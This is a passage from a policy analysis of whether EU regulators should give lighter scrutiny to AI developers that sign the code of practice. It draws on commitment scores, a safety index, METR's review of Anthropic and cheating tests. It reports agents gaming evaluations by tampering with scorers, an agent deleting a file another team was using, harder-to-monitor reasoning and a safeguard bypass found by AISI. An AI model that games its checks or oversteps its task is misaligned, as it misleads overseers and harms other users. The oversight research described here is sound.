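| Action | Type of scrutiny | What it reveals about relief |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogues since 2025 | Mostly planned | Little, because the AI Office does not publish how often it meets each developer |
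| August requests about safety | Probably planned, though they came weeks after the incidents | Potentially useful if the recipients were known |
| August requests about copyright | Planned, based on missing summaries and unanswered questions | Little without comparing developers with similar records |
| October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Triggered by the incidents | Little, because a regulator could hardly ignore them |
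| Formal investigations reported as planned | Triggered, if they open | Little, for the same reason |

Outside reports are likely to prompt more scrutiny of AI developers. By the time its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. As in workplace safety, the AI Office may question signatories less often on its own initiative but just as often after complaints.

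Even a complete list of recipients might not settle the matter, because there are so few advanced developers. Suppose ten of them have signed the code and three have not, and the Commission sends safety questions to all three non-signatories but only five of the signatories. The gap between 100 percent and 50 percent looks large but could be due to chance, since a random selection of eight of the 13 companies would include all three non-signatories about 20 percent of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if no more than two signatories had received questions. With two, the probability would be about 3.5 percent.

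Counting formal requests could also exaggerate relief. If the AI Office questions signatories in regular meetings and non-signatories by formal letter, signatories will seem to get less scrutiny even if both groups are asked the same questions. Meetings are still easier on developers in one respect, because the Act provides fines for misleading answers to a formal request, while a developer that gives vague answers in a meeting mainly risks receiving a formal request. OSHA's evaluations of programme members are easier on firms than inspections in a similar way.

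The Commission could make a proper test possible by publishing annually how many signatories and non-signatories received requests, how many questions it asked each group and how much access to models it demanded. It could leave out company names, although readers might still guess who the non-signatories were if there were only a few. Over several years, researchers could also check whether scrutiny of a developer changes after it signs or withdraws. They would have to allow for incidents, because a company might sign when it expects trouble.

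### Legal defences in the United States

American states that reward AI companies for following a recognised standard have mostly offered protection from liability rather than fewer inspections. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a company avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. One such framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The state's attorney general can still investigate the company.

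Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, gave a similar defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and both discovered and corrected a violation. It also presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's requirements, although the attorney general could challenge this with evidence. The legislature later postponed the law. In California, an early version of SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

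In the deterrence condition, a legal defence reduces the fine, *F*, while fewer inspections reduce the chance of being caught, *p*. A company that relies on a defence usually has to prove that it followed the standard, and its opponent can contest the evidence, whereas a company that gets fewer inspections doesn't have to prove anything, and the regulator may never learn that it broke its commitments. A defence is therefore less likely to reward empty promises, but the company's compliance is tested only if someone notices the harm and brings a case. SB 813 would have weakened this advantage, because the certificate itself would have supplied the defence.

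Signatories to the EU code may face fewer questions and lower fines. But following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity, so they can still lose a case.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties against developers that do not comply. Because all of these developers must have a framework, having one gives the state no reason to treat a developer more leniently.

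## Outside checks on AI developers' voluntary commitments

Checking signatories less makes sense only if developers that sign the code of practice, or adopt a safety framework, behave more safely than those that don't. The AI Office hasn't been enforcing the rules long enough to show whether they do. But outsiders have scored developers' public documents, examined one developer's internal evidence and tested how often models cheat.

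### Commitments to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

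The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, did worst with 13 percent. Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

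A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

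The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Much of this gap is probably a selection effect, because the forum's members build the kind of advanced models that the White House had in mind, while some of the other companies largely do not develop models. Companies also earned credit on one of the 30 indicators mainly by belonging to the forum, but this accounts for at most 3 points of the 33-point gap.

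All 16 companies had made the commitments, so the study has no comparison group and cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment, partly to make clear what they would not have done otherwise.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, including some that have signed the EU code and some that have not. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had a panel of experts grade them on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The table shows the results published in July 2026 alongside the White House scores.

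| Developer | EU code of practice | White House score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 80% | C+, 1st of 9 |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | 83% | C, 2nd |
| Google | Signed in full | 77% | C, 3rd |
| Meta | Refused | 67% | 4th |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Not scored | F, 7th |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not scored | F, 8th |
| Mistral AI | Signed in full | Not scored | F, 9th |

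Signing the code is a poor predictor of a developer's rank in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral signed all of it and came last. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, although it had signed the chapter on safety, and Meta, which refused to sign, has risen from sixth to fourth.

The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have all signed the code, but they also had the three highest White House scores at the end of 2024, about six months before the Commission published it. They may have signed because they already did most of what it requires.

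eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, because they combine technical risk assessment with factors such as governance and transparency. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer that publishes little loses marks even if its models are safe.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

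Even a developer that publishes a lot can leave out something important. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on its models' risks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has had unusual access to the evidence behind them. In November 2026, METR suggested that Anthropic's August report could have included more about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

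Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording, "less than two", was defensible. But it did not show how uncertain the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as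 before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) questions Anthropic's candour more than its assessment of the danger. METR agrees that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator that relied on the public report would probably have missed this.

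Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up.

### How often signatories' models cheat

Tests of the models themselves depend much less on what developers choose to publish. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the system that scores them. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

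Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows, for nine of the 20 models, the share of runs in which each cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
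| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest and highest cheating rates both came from models whose developers signed the whole code. Every developer in the table has signed at least the safety chapter, so the table can't show whether signatories do better than other developers. But it does show that knowing a developer has signed is very little help in predicting how often a particular model will cheat. Gray Swan also tested four models whose weights anyone can download. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as their developers. Those models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, which is within the range for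 Google's models alone.

Models from the same developer can differ widely in how often they cheat. Google's worst model cheated nearly eight times as often as its best, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But a regulator that treated all of Google's models alike would misjudge at least one of them.

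The test also does not measure compliance with the code, which mainly covers how developers assess and limit severe risks. A developer could follow the code carefully and still release a model that sometimes cheats on routine work. The ranking also depends on the test, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is not entirely independent of them.

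The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested for cheating, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers the cybersecurity results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including a cheating rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI's tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the rates are not comparable, but AISI's results confirm that signatories' models cheat.

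### Arguments for and against relief

Inspecting trustworthy firms less frees inspectors to examine others. This is a good argument for relief in workplace safety, where OSHA can send its inspectors to thousands of more dangerous sites. It is weaker for AI, even though few people can evaluate an advanced model. So many of the leading developers have signed the code that if the AI Office checked signatories less, it would have few equally powerful models to check instead.

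The work may also be manageable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 staff-weeks. Ten like it would take about a sixth of the yearly working time of the 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit, if each works 44 weeks a year. A full evaluation would take longer, because METR studied only one question at a company that cooperated. Even so, the office could look closely at every major developer every few years.

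Relief might also encourage more developers to join, and the AI Office can compare developers more easily if they all follow the same code. But most of the leading American developers signed the code when the Commission had only vaguely promised lighter treatment. Relief also attracts violators unless joining is harder for them than for other firms, and completing a form is no harder for them.

Disclosure is a better reason to offer relief. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information in August that it did not have to disclose. For example, the company admitted to an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous content, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Developers will disclose less if regulators pursue those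 that make such admissions and leave silent ones alone.

However, thezvi's praise assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst, and only an outside check can establish that. A regulator can reward disclosure without giving up such checks. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for violations that firms report but does not promise fewer inspections. The AI Office could do the same with its fines.

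A serious objection to relief is that developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can keep their promises by weakening them. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also gave none of the frameworks more than a B− and failed two of the nine developers in this area.

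Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the code only slightly limits developers' freedom to set their own standards. Developers still decide what is relevant and how fully to justify it. OpenAI, for instance, reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. That decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it by its own standards. A regulator could answer this objection by judging for itself whether a framework is adequate and giving no credit for merely having one.

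It's also hard to judge developers by their track records, because the harms that matter most are very rare. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. Over five years, the first has a 95 percent chance of keeping a clean record and the second a 99.5 percent chance. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of which developer is safer, even though the first is ten times as dangerous.

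Smaller failures, such as cheating on tests, are common enough to measure. How well they predict severe harm is uncertain, but Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Finally, regulators often learn about incidents from the developers themselves. This is less of a problem when an incident has an outside victim who can report it. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. A failure inside a company, like the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, has no obvious victim to report it. A signatory with no recorded incidents may be safe, or it may have looked less carefully than Anthropic did. Whistleblowers can help, but only with problems that someone inside has noticed.

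### Making relief harder to abuse

The regulator can avoid some of these problems by continuing to check signatories at random. Suppose the AI Office evaluates two of ten leading signatories each year, and an evaluation always finds a violation if there is one. A signatory that breaks the rules then has a 20 percent chance of being caught each year. If its maximum fine is €300 million, its expected fine is up to €60 million, which may well be more than it would save by neglecting its commitments. The AI Office would also learn how often signatories break the rules, which OSHA cannot easily learn about the worksites it exempts.

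Even with two evaluations a year, a given signatory would have a 33 percent chance of avoiding evaluation for five years, by which time it would have replaced its models many times. The office could instead run a shorter test on one randomly chosen model from every signatory each year. Gray Swan already tests new releases from many developers, so this seems feasible for at least some risks.

Regulators would have better evidence than a signature if they tied relief to verified results. A developer whose security passed an outside test might get fewer questions about security for a year, but no fewer about cheating or copyright. Because models from one developer differ so much, the relief would have to apply to the model that passed, not to the whole company. Developers might train their models to do well on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, and a regulator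 would need to do the same.

This approach works only if commitments are specific enough to verify. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want governments to tailor commitments to what each company does, so that a company without its own models doesn't promise to protect model weights. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for the part of the code that asks developers to decide who is responsible for managing severe risks. Such a checklist can confirm that a developer has given someone the job, but not that the person does it well.

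After a serious incident, a regulator should investigate members and non-members alike. OSHA does this under its Voluntary Protection Programs, and the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it will too. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge the Commission to go beyond questions and be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. This would prevent a signature from protecting a developer that has caused harm, but only if the regulator learns of the incident.

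Removal from the programme also has to be fast. OSHA gives worksites with high injury rates two years to improve, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. The AI Office could suspend a signatory's lighter treatment as soon as it finds a broken commitment and restore it after a successful evaluation. Developers might then hide their failures. To avoid this, the office could let developers that promptly report a problem keep their relief during a short review, and withdraw relief at once from those that conceal one.

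All of these measures depend on someone outside the company being able to check the facts. The open letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about evaluation results and computing power use. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the value judgements developers have to make, such as when to stop testing. Developers would then have to explain each decision, making it easier to compare developers and challenge their choices.

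Independent reviewers currently depend on the developer's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can legally demand documents and access to models. It could use evidence like that in METR's assessment to check the developer's conclusions, and protect trade secrets by not publishing that evidence.

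Reviewers also need access at the right time. In six hours, AISI found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the method worked for every kind of request AISI tried. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to test the final version properly. A regulator that grants relief based on an evaluation therefore has to test the version the public will use, and retest it when the developer changes the safeguards.
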